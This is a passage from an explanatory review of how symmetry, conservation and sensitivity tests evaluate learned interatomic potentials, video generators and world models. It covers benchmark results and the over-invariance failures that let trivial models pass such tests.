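| Symmetry and invariance | 5 | rotating a cluster of atoms must leave its energy unchanged |
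| Self-consistency | 5 | the force along a bond must match the slope of the energy |
| Thermal equilibrium | 3 | each vibration must hold the right share of the thermal energy |
| Smoothness | 1 | stretching a bond must not cause sudden jumps in the force |

Each probe measures a deviation *d* from the exact rule and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = exp(−*d*/λ)

The constant λ sets the strictness. A deviation equal to λ scores 0.37, and one ten times as large scores 0.00005.

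The rotation probe turns a cluster of 13 atoms to eight random orientations. The deviation is the average change in energy (in meV) plus the average mismatch in the forces (in meV/Å), and λ is 1. Potentials with built-in rotational symmetry, such as the MACE, NequIP and GRACE families, scored above 0.98. The PET, ORB and AllScAIP families, which learn the symmetry from data, scored 0.000.

These zeros can occur even when symmetry errors are small compared with other errors. Suppose a potential's typical force error is 50 meV/Å and its symmetry error is 31% of that, the median ratio that Domina and colleagues found for forces. The mismatch would be about 15 meV/Å, and the score would be at most exp(−15), or about 0.0000003. The probe shows that the symmetry is far from exact by a strict standard, but it doesn't measure how much the asymmetry affects a simulation. An isolated cluster of 13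 atoms is also an unusual input for a potential trained mainly on crystals, just as a single water molecule was for a model trained on liquid water.

Another probe checks whether a model predicts the same stress for a crystal and its inverted copy. The deviation is the difference between the crystal's stress and the average of the two, as a fraction of that average. Here λ is 0.001, so a deviation of 1% scores 0.00005. The largest PET model scored 0.30. The published score is an average over the ten elements tested, so 0.30 could mean a deviation of about 0.12% for every element, or perfect scores for three elements and scores near zero for the other seven.

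The overall certificate magnifies a single failure further because it is the geometric mean of the 14 probe scores, each with a minimum of 10⁻¹². One score at the minimum limits the total to 0.14 even if the other 13 are perfect. The largest PET model scored 0.11 overall, but would score about 0.76 without the rotation probe. Hänseroth and Dreßler therefore recommend reading the probes separately.

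Numerical precision complicates the comparison too. Only 14 of the potentials, all from the MACE and DPA families, could run in double precision. Their median certificate was 0.91, compared with 0.71 for the 50 that ran in single precision, so the effects of rounding and architecture are hard to separate. Rounding matters most in probes that estimate slopes from small differences between large numbers. It can't explain the zeros on the rotation probe, because several NequIP and GRACE models also ran in single precision and scored at least 0.997 on that probe.

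### The Lennard-Jones control

The Lennard-Jones formula, the textbook rule for the energy of a pair of atoms, had the highest certificate in the main comparison, 0.99. The best learned potential scored 0.95. Hänseroth and Dreßler included the formula as a control to show how an exactly consistent potential would score. Its score was below 1 mainly because the thermal probes use short simulations, whose averages are noisy.

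The Lennard-Jones formula is not an accurate model of the elements in the test, which included carbon, silicon and sodium. Carbon and silicon atoms form bonds at preferred angles, and a rule that adds up pairs of atoms can't represent those angles directly. Yet it automatically passes one of the probes, which checks that the extra energy of three atoms, beyond the sum of their pairs, fades away as one atom moves off. The formula has no such extra energy at any distance. Hänseroth and Dreßler therefore describe a high certificate as necessary but not sufficient.

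They also altered the formula to show that a more accurate version can be less symmetric. One version added a small energy that depended on each atom's position along a fixed direction. Its average energy error, measured against the original formula, was 0.024, and it scored 0 on the rotation probe. Another version added an energy that depended only on each atom's distance from the centre of the cluster. It scored 1, although its error was almost four times as large, at 0.089.

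The first version would have passed a test that checked only energies, because the test cluster was so regular that the added energy stayed the same in every orientation. Only the forces failed to rotate with the atoms. A tester who checks a single output on a highly symmetric input can miss a violation.

A final experiment shows that a potential with exact rotational symmetry can still fail in other ways. Hänseroth and Dreßler took a MACE potential, which has the symmetry built in, and trained it further on 572 calculations for samples of molybdenum disulfide, a layered crystal, that were missing some sulfur atoms. They compared three training methods.

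| Method | Force error on held-out data (meV/Å) | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust all the weights | 55 | 0.04 |
| Add a small set of new weights and freeze the rest | 60 | 0.88 |
| Also train on some of the original data | 151 | 0.99 |

The model with the lowest force error had the worst certificate. It still passed the rotation and inversion probes almost perfectly, because training cannot remove a built-in symmetry. It failed other probes, including those for the energy of three atoms and the consistency between forces and stress. In its simulation of a crystal of pure sulfur at 300 kelvin, the temperature rose to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps, and the simulation broke down at step 140. The other two models completed all 10,000 steps.

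## Do video models obey the symmetries of space and motion?

Current video models usually break these symmetries. In generated videos, two balls dropped side by side often fall at different rates, and balls roll over barriers higher than their starting point. When the camera turns away from an event and then returns, the event has often not progressed. But faults in rendering, tracking and prompting can produce similar results, and some published scores don't separate these faults from physics errors.

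### Gravity without units

A generated video has no known scale for length or time. Suppose a ball takes 0.9 seconds to fall what looks like one metre, twice as long as it would on Earth. We can't tell from the frames whether gravity in the video is a quarter of its real strength, the video is in slow motion at half speed, or the drop is really four metres.

Comparing two falls in the same video avoids the problem. A ball released from rest at height *h* lands after a time *t*, where *h* = ½*gt*². Dividing this equation for one ball by the same equation for another gives

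*h*₁/*h*₂ = *t*₁²/*t*₂²

The ratio of two fall times depends only on the ratio of the heights, because the strength of gravity, *g*, cancels. A wrong length scale multiplies both heights by the same factor, and a wrong clock does the same to both times, so neither affects the ratios. Fall time grows as the square root of height, so a fall from four times the height must take twice as long in any units. The stretching test gives the same exponent of 1/2 for a constant force.

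*Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to models that continue a video from a starting image. Its first test used single balls dropped from known heights of 0.5 to 4 metres. Without any correction to the clips' timing, average gravity was between 1.51 and 2.27 m/s², compared with 9.81 on Earth. Speeding up each model's clips by a constant factor brought the averages close to 9.81, but the results for individual clips still ranged from about 1 to over 300, so slow playback can't be the whole explanation.

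They then dropped two identical balls at the same time from different heights. When the lower ball lands, the upper one should have fallen the same distance, because starting higher doesn't change how a ball falls. The last two columns show how many extra frames (at 24 frames per second) the upper ball needed to fall that distance.

| Model | Average gravity (m/s²) | Extra frames, average | Extra frames, range |
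|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 2.27 | 6.7 | −42 to 28 |
| Wan 14B | 2.18 | 2.2 | −14 to 16 |
| Cosmos 2B | 1.85 | −2.8 | −35 to 23 |
| Wan 5B | 1.81 | −4.2 | −35 to 30 |
| Cosmos 14B | 1.51 | 4.0 | −36 to 30 |
| Wan 5B, fine-tuned | 6.43 | −1.0 | −8 to 4 |

The ranges matter more than the averages, because a model that is 20 frames early in one clip and 20 frames late in the next has an average error of zero.

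Counting extra frames also cancels any delay the balls share, because it subtracts one landing time from the other, whereas the delay distorts the ratio. If balls dropped from one and four metres both hover for 0.3 seconds before falling, they land after about 0.75 and 1.2 seconds. The squared ratio of these times is 2.6 instead of 4, even though both balls accelerated correctly once they began to fall.

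The last row shows Wan 5B after fine-tuning on 100 clips of single falling balls. Its gravity rose from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s², which should by itself cut the time differences roughly in half. Their range shrank to less than a fifth of what it was, so the model also became more consistent between the two balls, although it had never trained on pairs. Its gravity still varied from 1.24 to 16.64 m/s² between clips.

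### Eight pairs of objects

The same team extended the method to other kinds of motion in *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026). They filmed pairs of objects in controlled experiments and asked six video generators to continue from the first frame. For example, blocks of different mass on identical slopes should reach the bottom together, and a pendulum four times as long should take twice as long to swing. The benchmark has 529 scenes covering eight phenomena, including versions with edited backgrounds.

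For most phenomena, the law implies that two quantities *F*₁ and *F*₂, one for each object, must be equal. The score is

score = 1 − |*F*₁ − *F*₂| / (|*F*₁| + |*F*₂|)

A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0.5 means one quantity is three times the other. For projectiles and collisions, the test only checks which object travels farther, so it tests a metamorphic relation but not a symmetry.

| Model | Gravity | Friction | Rotational inertia | Pendulum | All eight |
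|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 14B | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Omni | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Wan 2.2 5B | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Cosmos 2.5 14B | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Cosmos 2.5 2B | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

All six scored around 0.8 on a standard benchmark of visual quality, so that benchmark reveals almost nothing about the differences in the table.

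The overall scores are hard to interpret because a clip scores zero if the objects don't move in roughly the expected direction. A score of 0.42 could mean that 42% of clips were perfect and the rest showed no proper motion, or that every clip showed proper motion but one quantity was nearly four times the other. Only the second case would be purely a failure of the physical relation. Reporting the share of usable clips separately from their average score would distinguish these cases.

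High scores can also be misleading. In the test of rotational inertia, a solid and a hollow cylinder roll down identical slopes, and the solid one should arrive first. Even if the hollow cylinder has a very thin wall, the solid one takes 87% as long. A model that makes both cylinders roll identically would therefore score about 0.93 without reproducing the difference being tested.

### The same law in a changed scene

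Another approach keeps the physical law and the starting state fixed and changes the shape of the scene. In *Motion Without State* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), nine models generated videos from images of a ball about to roll along a track or bounce off angled paddles. The researchers compared more than 5,000 videos with simulations of the same scenes.

The clearest test places a hump on the track. A ball released from rest can't roll over anything higher than its starting point, whatever the strength of gravity or the speed of the video. When the prompt said only that the ball moves along the track under gravity, generated balls still crossed 43 of 49 humps that were too high. On ramps that went down and then up, the balls climbed above their starting height in 63 of 72 usable videos.

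The ball's motion on wavy tracks suggests why. A real ball is fastest at the bottom of each dip, because its speed depends on how far it has descended in total. In eight of the nine models, the ball was fastest 15 to 41 degrees earlier in the cycle, closer to the steepest part of the slope. The track's overall downhill slope also sped the ball up by less than a third of the expected amount, after allowing for the pace of the video. Li and colleagues reproduced much of this with a ball whose speed depends on the slope over roughly the last 0.1 to 0.7 seconds. Such a ball looks right on a short stretch of track, but its speed doesn't reflect the total height it has lost.

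In three of the four models the researchers tested for this, requesting a longer clip also slowed the motion, so that events took almost proportionally longer. Gravity calculated from the same scene was 5.6 to 7.3 times as strong in a 3-second clip as in an 8-second one. A figure such as 1.81 m/s² therefore describes a model at a particular clip length, which is another reason to prefer ratios.

### Moving the camera and coming back

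Interactive video models let a user move through a generated scene. If the scene is static, a camera movement followed by its inverse must restore the original view. With *s* for the scene as the camera sees it and *a* for the movement, the condition is

*f*(*f*(*s*, *a*), *a*⁻¹) = *s*

*World Models as Group Actions* (2026) adds two related conditions. A command to do nothing must have no effect, and different ways of dividing the same movement must end in the same place. The paper reports violations of all three conditions.

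A model can pass the return test by never moving the camera. *WBench* (2026) therefore lowers the score when the view barely changes along the way. For example, if the final frame has a similarity of 0.98 to the first but no sampled frame in between falls below 0.97, the score drops from 0.98 to about 0.2. *WorldExam* (2026) gives a high score only if the camera returns and the view matches. A benchmark in *Learning to Retrieve* (2026) uses real footage played forwards and then backwards, which provides a true frame for every viewpoint. The camera then moves on for another 32 steps, which catches models that freeze after returning.

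A model can also fail the test without forgetting anything. If "left" turns the camera by 30 degrees and "right" turns it by 27, the camera ends up 3 degrees from where it started, even in a stable scene. Wang, Nie and colleagues (*StrideWorld*, 2026) found that opposite commands don't cancel in many current models, so they measured how far each command moved the camera over its first four steps and used those distances to predict where longer routes should end. They separately used the camera position recovered from the frames to check whether points in the scene stayed in place, so that errors in camera control wouldn't count as deformation of the scene.

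A test of 15 models on 54,600 videos allowed for a constant error in the scene's depth. Every model except Lyra 2.0 still deformed the scene as the camera moved. Lyra 2.0 stores a three-dimensional record of the surfaces it has shown.

Some routes contained the same sideways and forward steps in different orders, so they should end at the same place. Turns and steps can't be swapped this way, because turning right and then walking leads to a different place than walking and then turning right. HY-World 2.0 and Lyra, which both scale movements to the estimated depth of the scene, finished within one step of the predicted position and heading on 84% and 76% of all routes, respectively. Most of the other models did so on less than a quarter. The rank correlation between how well a model preserved the scene and how well it followed routes was about zero.

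### What happens while the camera is away

In a changing world, the old view is the wrong answer. Suppose a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away. When the camera returns, the cat should be on the bed. The correct condition compares the result with what would have happened if the camera had stayed still for the same time:

*f*(*f*(*s*, *a*), *a*⁻¹) = *f*(*f*(*s*, 0), 0)

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, tested this with 9,600 videos from 23 models. They scored only the 2,073 videos in which the object left the view and came back recognizable. Objects often came back in the state they were in when the camera turned away, as though the event had paused.

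Lu and colleagues conclude that visible quality is a poor guide to whether the returned object is correct. This holds for image quality in the narrow sense, since freedom from visual defects correlated with the state of the returned object at only about 0.35 across the models. But consistency during the visible part of the event correlated fairly strongly with consistency after the return, at 0.60 to 0.79. Some averages rest on very few videos. The object returned in only 1% of clips from the model with the highest score for returned objects, compared with 73% of clips from Gen3C.

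Gen3C stores the geometry of a scene, which helps it bring objects back but not update them. It scored 0.71 for objects that should have moved to a new place, but 0.56 for objects that should have changed in place, for example by folding or tipping over. A model that replays a stored scene could therefore do well on a return test in a static room and badly on this one.

### Memory that moves with the world

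*Flow Equivariant World Models* (Lillemark, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds motion into a model's memory. The network has an internal map of its surroundings, including the parts out of view.

1. It writes what the camera sees into the matching part of the map.
2. It shifts the map to compensate for the camera's own movement.
3. It keeps several copies of the map, each drifting at a different speed and direction, so that a moving object can stay aligned with one of them.
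4. It reads the next view from the part of the map now in front of the camera.

Suppose an object moves two squares to the right per step and the camera moves three squares in the same direction. Relative to the camera, the object moves one square to the left per step. The copy that drifts two squares to the right also moves one square to the left relative to the camera, so it stays aligned with the object even when the object is out of sight.

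The researchers compared this network with a diffusion model (the usual type of video generator), a diffusion model with extra memory, and a recurrent network. They used two test worlds, one with drifting digits and one with blocks bouncing around a room. The table shows the mean squared pixel error over predictions much longer than those used in training.

| Model | Digits, 150 frames | Blocks, 210 frames |
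|---|---|---|
| Flow-equivariant | 0.0018 | 0.0015 |
| Without the drifting copies | 0.0334 | 0.0096 |
| Also without the camera shift | 0.1333 | 0.0126 |
| Diffusion | 0.2111 | 0.0217 |
| Diffusion with memory | 0.1688 | 0.0226 |
| Recurrent (DreamerV3) | – | 0.0165 |

The second and third rows show that both kinds of motion contribute to the advantage. The worlds suit the design, however, because their objects are rigid and the network knows exactly how the camera moves. Lillemark and colleagues have not yet tested the network on realistic video.

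In the block world, the network had to learn how to convert a first-person view into its map, so its equivariance was not guaranteed. The researchers trained a small decoder to read the blocks' positions from the network's memory, and checked whether the decoded positions shifted as the blocks moved. The error fell from 6.96 units before training to 0.22 after. The diffusion model's error was 2.36, but this figure means little because the decoder found the right positions in less than 1% of that model's frames.

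### Symmetry and conservation

Noether's theorem, which Emmy Noether published in 1918, connects symmetries to conservation laws. Energy is conserved if the laws of a system are the same at all times, momentum if they are the same in all places, and angular momentum if they are the same in all directions.

The theorem applies only to continuous symmetries, which excludes mirror reflection. The motion must also follow from an action, a quantity calculated for each possible path, which is stationary for the path the system takes. The symmetry has to preserve this action, apart from terms that don't affect the motion. Stretching a fall to four times the height and twice the duration gives another valid fall but multiplies the action by eight, so the theorem doesn't provide a conservation law corresponding to the ratio test for gravity.

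A model can respect a symmetry without conserving anything, because its predictions don't have to follow from an action. Suppose a model predicts that a puck on frictionless ice keeps 90% of its velocity at each step. The rule is the same everywhere, in every direction and at every step, so the model passes every test of those symmetries. Yet the puck loses 10% of its momentum and 19% of its kinetic energy per step. The same rule would be reasonable for a puck on a rough floor, where a real puck also loses energy to friction.

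Conservation therefore needs its own test. Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems*, built a benchmark called Morpheus from about 130 filmed experiments with falling, rolling, swinging and colliding objects. It tracks each object and measures how much the quantities that should be constant vary over time. For a falling ball with speed *v* at height *y*, one of these is the energy per unit of mass:

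*E*/*m* = ½*v*² + *gy*

The value of *g* has to match the video's units. If a ball falls in perfect slow motion and the tester uses Earth's gravity, the ball's energy will appear to change even though its motion obeys a consistent law.

A second score measures how well the path fits the equations of motion. Real videos scored at least 0.90 for conservation and 0.96 for the equations. The best generator, a version of Wan 2.1 that received both the first and the last frame, reached a combined score of 0.66. Models that received only the first frame did worse, though they also had to infer the objects' speed.

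An object that never moves conserves energy perfectly, so Morpheus discards motionless videos and gives them a conservation score of zero. It does the same with videos in which objects vanish or multiply. It discarded more than 45% of the videos from two models, LTX-Video and PyramidalFlow, which often produced still objects. As in *Principia*, a low combined score can therefore result from either unusable videos or broken conservation laws, but Tragoudaras and colleagues also publish the discard rates.

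### Faults in tracking, judging and prompting

Tracking errors probably explain little of the gap between real and generated videos. *Principia* measured scores between 0.88 and 1 on real recordings of all eight phenomena. Thozhiyoor and colleagues also added artificial camera movement to those recordings, which made little difference except for projectiles, where a 10% sideways pan cut the score from 1 to 0.42. Tragoudaras and colleagues added noise and gaps to the tracked paths, and their total score changed by at most 3%. But generated objects can deform in ways that real ones don't, so researchers still have to check some tracked paths by eye.

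An AI judge would be worse than the measurements. When Tragoudaras and colleagues gave their videos to a vision-language model trained to assess physical plausibility, it accepted only 23.6% of the real ones and 13.9% of the generated ones.

The prompt can make a model look better than it is. Li and colleagues used two prompts for the paddle scenes, one saying that the ball comes to rest in a tray and one leaving the outcome open. When the prompt named the tray, the ball reached it in 98% to 100% of videos in six of the seven models tested. To check whether the ball's motion would have taken it there, the researchers took its position and velocity after its last correct bounce and let a simulator continue from that point. The simulated balls reached the tray 14 to 76 percentage points less often than the balls in the videos. When the prompt left the outcome open, the share of balls reaching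 the tray within the clip fell by 33 to 96 points across all seven models, partly because the balls moved more slowly and some clips ended before they could arrive.

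## Can a model pass by ignoring what matters?

A model that gives the same answer to every input passes every invariance test. Trained models rarely do this, but many ignore some of the differences that determine the right answer. This failure is called over-invariance, and it raises the model's score on invariance tests. Detecting it requires a sensitivity test, which checks that the output changes when the correct answer changes.

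Equivariance tests have the same weakness. A world model of an agent on a grid passes even if it always predicts that the agent stays where it is, because rotating the state and the action also rotates the predicted square.

### Changing an image but not its scores

The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier fail. In the usual kind, a change too small to matter to a person changes the prediction. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues described the opposite kind in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). In these invariance-based adversarial examples, the true label changes but the prediction does not.

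They built these images with an invertible network, which discards nothing and can therefore run backwards from its output to an image.

1. The network converts a photograph into an equally long list of numbers. A thousand of these are the raw scores for the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, and the classifier ignores the rest.
2. The researchers combine the scores from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another.
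3. They run the network backwards on the combined list to produce a new image.

The new image has exactly the same scores as the first photograph but looks like the second. Almost any content can be combined with any set of scores in this way. The invertible network was about as accurate as common classifiers of its time, and a search found similar images for a standard network, so the invertible design did not cause the problem.

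Every classifier has to ignore something, such as the background, but the numbers ignored here still contained information about the class. In the experiments on handwritten digits, a second classifier trained only on those numbers was more accurate than the original.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which does not require a network to use all the evidence for the right label. To show this, they added one pixel to each training digit, in a position that revealed its class. A standard network made no errors on the training images but misclassified 74% of test digits without the pixel. The invertible network misclassified 57%. Penalizing it whenever the ignored numbers revealed the class reduced its error rate to 35%.

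### How robustness training can make the problem worse

Defences against ordinary adversarial examples usually train a classifier to give the same answer for every image within a set distance of the original. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this can increase over-invariance, because some of those images may have a different true label.

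Suppose a change of size 0.3 turns a picture of a 3 into a 5, while a smudge of size 0.4 leaves it recognizable as a 3. A classifier that keeps its answer only for changes up to 0.2 may misread the smudged 3, but one that keeps its answer for all changes up to 0.4 must call the 5 a 3. No single distance prevents both errors, because a larger change in pixels is not always a larger change in meaning.

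Tramèr and colleagues looked for small changes that alter a digit's label. They took a digit and searched the training set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations. In one version of the method, they divided the difference between the two images into clusters of pixels and applied only some of the clusters. They also altered some digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results.

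The researchers compared the classifiers' answers with people's on images whose label had changed. When only a few pixels differed from the original, an undefended classifier agreed with people 80% of the time, while five defended classifiers agreed 27% to 58%.

One defence came with a proof that the classifier would keep the original label for 87% of test digits, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof was correct, but such changes can alter the true label. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand within this limit, the classifier agreed with people only 12% of the time.

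Ordinary test sets do not reveal the problem because they contain no such images. A classifier can do well on them with crude features that stay the same even when an image changes a lot. For example, Tramèr and colleagues note that the number of bright pixels helps to identify 8s in this data set, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

A true symmetry avoids the conflict in principle, because the transformation never changes the correct answer. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the robustness training, the classifiers agreed with people more often, though still less often than the undefended classifier. But training for a true symmetry can make a network less sensitive to other changes, as Moskalev and colleagues found with their penalty for rotation.

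Training on label-changing images helps too. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) found that robustness training alone reduced a classifier's accuracy on label-changing images from 80% to 58%. Training on both label-changing and ordinary adversarial examples at once gave 71% accuracy on the label-changing images, but accuracy on the ordinary ones was 79%, compared with 89% after robustness training alone.

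### FlipTest and scenes near a tipping point

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 video models for over-invariance. Its benchmark, FlipTest, uses scenes in which a small difference decides what happens next. For example, a cube near the edge of a desk stays put if its centre of mass is 2.9 cm inside the edge, but falls if its centre of mass is 2.9 cm past the edge. Each model received a single frame and a prompt that named the possible outcomes without revealing the right one. Two AI judges then watched the generated video and reported which outcome it showed.

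The first level has 300 pairs of nearly identical frames with different outcomes, half from simulations and half based on real scenes. A model solves a pair only if both videos show the right outcome, so a model that always shows the same outcome would solve none and random guessing would solve 25%. The best of the 11 models, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3% of the real pairs and 5.3% of the simulated ones, or 18.3% overall.

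| Result for the pair | Real pairs | Simulated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes right | 307 | 60 |
| Same outcome in both videos | 912 | 857 |
| Different outcomes, but not both right | 55 | 42 |
| Unclear video, or the judges disagreed | 376 | 691 |

The most common result was the same outcome twice, as over-invariance predicts. Luo and colleagues count unclear videos as wrong, which lowers the scores, but even when both videos in a pair were clear, the best model solved only 22% of the pairs.

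When the models showed different outcomes for a real pair, both were right 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A score below 25% therefore doesn't mean that a model has less information about the outcomes than a random guesser. The figure was only 59% on simulated pairs. Luo and colleagues suggest that real scenes contain familiar cues, such as a ring clearly wider than its post.

The second level tests whether predictions change only when they should. It uses groups of four simulated frames in which an object moves by the same amount at each step but crosses the tipping point only at the middle one. Luo and colleagues take the rate at which a model's prediction changes on the middle step and subtract the rate on the outer steps. The difference was between −0.07 and +0.07 for every video model, and never distinguishable from zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that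 answered in words from the same frames, changed its answer on 61% of the middle steps and 15% of the outer ones, a difference of +0.46.

Errors by the judges affect only the video models, which makes this comparison somewhat unfair. One judge matched human labels on 79% of a sample of 600 videos. If a fifth of the judgements were wrong at random, a video model as selective as Gemini 3.6 Flash would score about +0.17, still well above the best video model's +0.07.

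The third level moves each scene across the tipping point in 30 small steps. For the three video models tested, the share of videos showing the event differed by at most 0.06 between the two sides of that point. For two vision-language models, the difference was about 0.6, although they began to predict the event slightly too early.

The frames therefore contain the information needed to predict the outcome. One of these two vision-language models, Gemini 4 Argon, also solved 87.3% of the real pairs. When it could write code to measure the image, it solved 93.3% of them and got 477 of the 480 sweep frames right. Simulating the measured scene with a physics engine changed only 4 of 761 answers.

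Video models have to draw the outcome as well as predict it, so Luo and colleagues repeated the first level with the right outcome stated in the prompt. The best model's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%, and every other model improved too. The repeat test used one judge instead of two, but that explains little of the increase. Scoring the original videos with that judge alone raises the best model's result on real pairs only from 31.3% to 34.7%. The models can usually draw either outcome, so their main weakness is working out which one follows from the frame. They also have some trouble drawing, since even the best model failed on about a quarter of the pairs when told the answer.

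### Pairing invariance with sensitivity

A good test pairs each transformation that must not change the answer with a transformation of similar size that must change it. The table shows how four imaginary models would do on questions with two possible answers. The random model picks either answer with equal probability for each input. The oversensitive model switches its answer after any visible change, and its answer to the original input is right half the time.

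| Model | Answer stays when it should | Answer changes when it should | Both answers right when they should differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Oversensitive | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Correct | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The constant model scores the same as the correct one in the first column, and the oversensitive model scores the same as the correct one in the second. The two columns together distinguish all four models. Averaging the columns would give all three bad models 50% and hide the differences between them.

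The last column is necessary because a model that always gives the opposite of the right answer would score 100% in the first two. But the last column isn't enough by itself, because the oversensitive model ranks above the random one there.

An invariance test and a sensitivity test should change the input by similar amounts, because a model might respond only to large changes. Suppose a model changes its prediction whenever a box moves by more than 10 cm. It would pass an invariance test that moves the box 1 cm along a table and a sensitivity test that moves it 20 cm, off the edge, even though it ignores where the table ends. For a molecule in a stable arrangement, a tester could compare a slight rotation, which leaves the energy unchanged, with a stretch that moves the atoms equally far and raises the energy. In chess, the sensitivity test can use positions one move apart, since a single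 blunder can turn a win into a loss.

Sensitivity tests require more knowledge than symmetry tests because the tester has to know that the correct answer changes, though not necessarily what it changes to.

The two changes should also be of the same kind, as Dong and Qin (2026) found in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*. They trained a transformer to connect all the points in a graph using the set of links with the lowest total weight. Attaching a new group of points through a single link can't affect which of the original links belong to that set, because it creates no new loop through them. Attaching the group through two links creates such a loop and can make one original link unnecessary. They used an exact algorithm to select cases where this happened.

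They then trained the model to ignore attachments that don't matter. The table compares standard training with one version of this invariance training.

| Test | Standard training | Invariance training |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction wrongly changes after a one-link attachment | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Prediction changes after a two-link attachment that matters | 97.6% | 68.9% |
| Prediction changes after a cost change that matters | 99.5% | 99.5% |

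The model had partly learned to ignore attachments in general. Its accuracy on unaltered graphs stayed about the same, and so did its response when the researchers changed the cost of an existing link. A tester who used only those two measures would conclude that invariance training had no drawbacks. Dong and Qin caution that their two sensitivity tests also differ in other ways, such as the cost of the new links, so they can't be sure which difference matters.

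Dong and Qin avoided the loss of sensitivity by running the conventionally trained model separately on each part of the graph held together by loops. An attachment through one link leaves the original graph's loops intact, so this method built in the invariance and eliminated every violation. The model still responded to 98.1% of the two-link attachments that mattered.

The paired design also works for language models. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses it to separate memory from reasoning. A model that reasons should adapt to a small edit that changes a problem's meaning and be unaffected by a paraphrase, but one that has memorized the problem may repeat the old answer after the edit. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), the stronger models handled rewording well, but all four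 models tested were unreliable at rejecting questions with an impossible premise.

### Does the prediction depend on the action?

For an explicit world model, a sensitivity test can change the action while keeping the state fixed. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, points out that a model is useless for planning if it predicts the same future whatever the action, even if every frame looks realistic. It finds that most benchmarks do not explicitly test for this.

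Training can encourage a model to ignore inputs that matter. If all the data come from an expert who always pushes a block towards its goal, a model can predict the next state without using the action. *AnyGoal* (2026) found that models trained on expert behaviour responded less to changed actions when the goal left the expert little choice.

Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, measure how accurately a model predicts the effect of changing an action:

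error = ‖predicted effect − true effect‖ / ‖true effect‖

Suppose a different push should move a block 2 cm further east. A model that ignores the action predicts no change, so its relative error is 1. A model that predicts 2 cm further west has a relative error of 2, although it would pass a test that checked only whether the prediction changed.

Gaggar and colleagues compared two versions of a model in simulated robot tasks, one trained on an expert's actions and one trained on expert actions with random noise added. The two predicted future states about equally well, but the version trained with noise was about 16% more accurate at predicting the effect of a changed action when pushing a cube, and about 48% more accurate when inserting a peg. Calculating the true effect requires returning to exactly the same state and trying another action, so for now this accuracy can be measured only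 in simulation.

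## What can tell apart two world models with the same symmetries?

Tests of the rules themselves can tell apart world models that have the same symmetries. Researchers edit a network's internal record of the state, check how the network generalizes from a few new examples, or search for inputs that make it break a rule. Finding the symmetry inside a network proves little, because almost any network contains it in some form.

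In the board game Othello, for example, a player must place a disc so that a straight line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's own. Every disc in that line then changes colour. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) introduces a variant called NoMidFlip, in which only the two discs at the ends of the line change colour. Both rules are the same in every direction and for both players, so they have the same symmetries, and a network that had learned the variant by mistake could pass every symmetry test for Othello. The two rules give the same result for lines of one or two discs and different results for longer ones.

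### Do hidden layers help?

A tester with access to the network might look for the symmetry in its internal activity instead of its outputs. Write *E* for the encoder, the part of the network that turns an input *x* into a list of internal numbers. The tester looks for a transformation *T* of those numbers that matches the transformation *g* of the input:

*E*(*gx*) = *T*(*E*(*x*))

If the encoder loses no information, such a *T* always exists. We can decode the activity to recover the input, transform the input, and encode the result:

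*T* = *E* ∘ *g* ∘ *E*⁻¹

*Transformation Coding* (2022) concludes that any encoder that gives different inputs different codes is equivariant to every group, including groups that are not symmetries of the domain. Suppose a network gives each of the 16 squares of a four-by-four grid its own random code. A quarter turn of the grid then corresponds to a fixed shuffle of the codes, and doing the shuffle four times restores the original order, even though the codes contain no information about which squares are neighbours.

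The existence of *T* is therefore not evidence, but its simplicity can be. A single matrix that works for all inputs is informative because most ways of arranging the codes would not allow one. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that a claim about internal representations must specify which transformations count as mere changes of description. The claim becomes weaker as more transformations are allowed. If any reversible *T* is allowed, the claim is only that the encoder lost no information.

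Even a matrix can fit trivially. If a network has 512 internal numbers, some matrix will perfectly fit any 512 linearly independent examples. A lookup table with a separate internal number for each input also has a suitable matrix, which just reorders the numbers. The tester should therefore fit the matrix on some inputs and check it on others.

### An information-theoretic measure

In October 2026, Schlesinger and colleagues proposed a measure that avoids choosing *T* altogether. Let *Z* be a layer's activity for an input and *Z*′ its activity for the transformed copy. The measure uses the entropy *H*, which is the average number of bits needed to identify a value, and the mutual information *I*, which is the number of bits that one value reveals about the other:

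score = 2*I*(*Z*; *Z*′) / (*H*(*Z*) + *H*(*Z*′))

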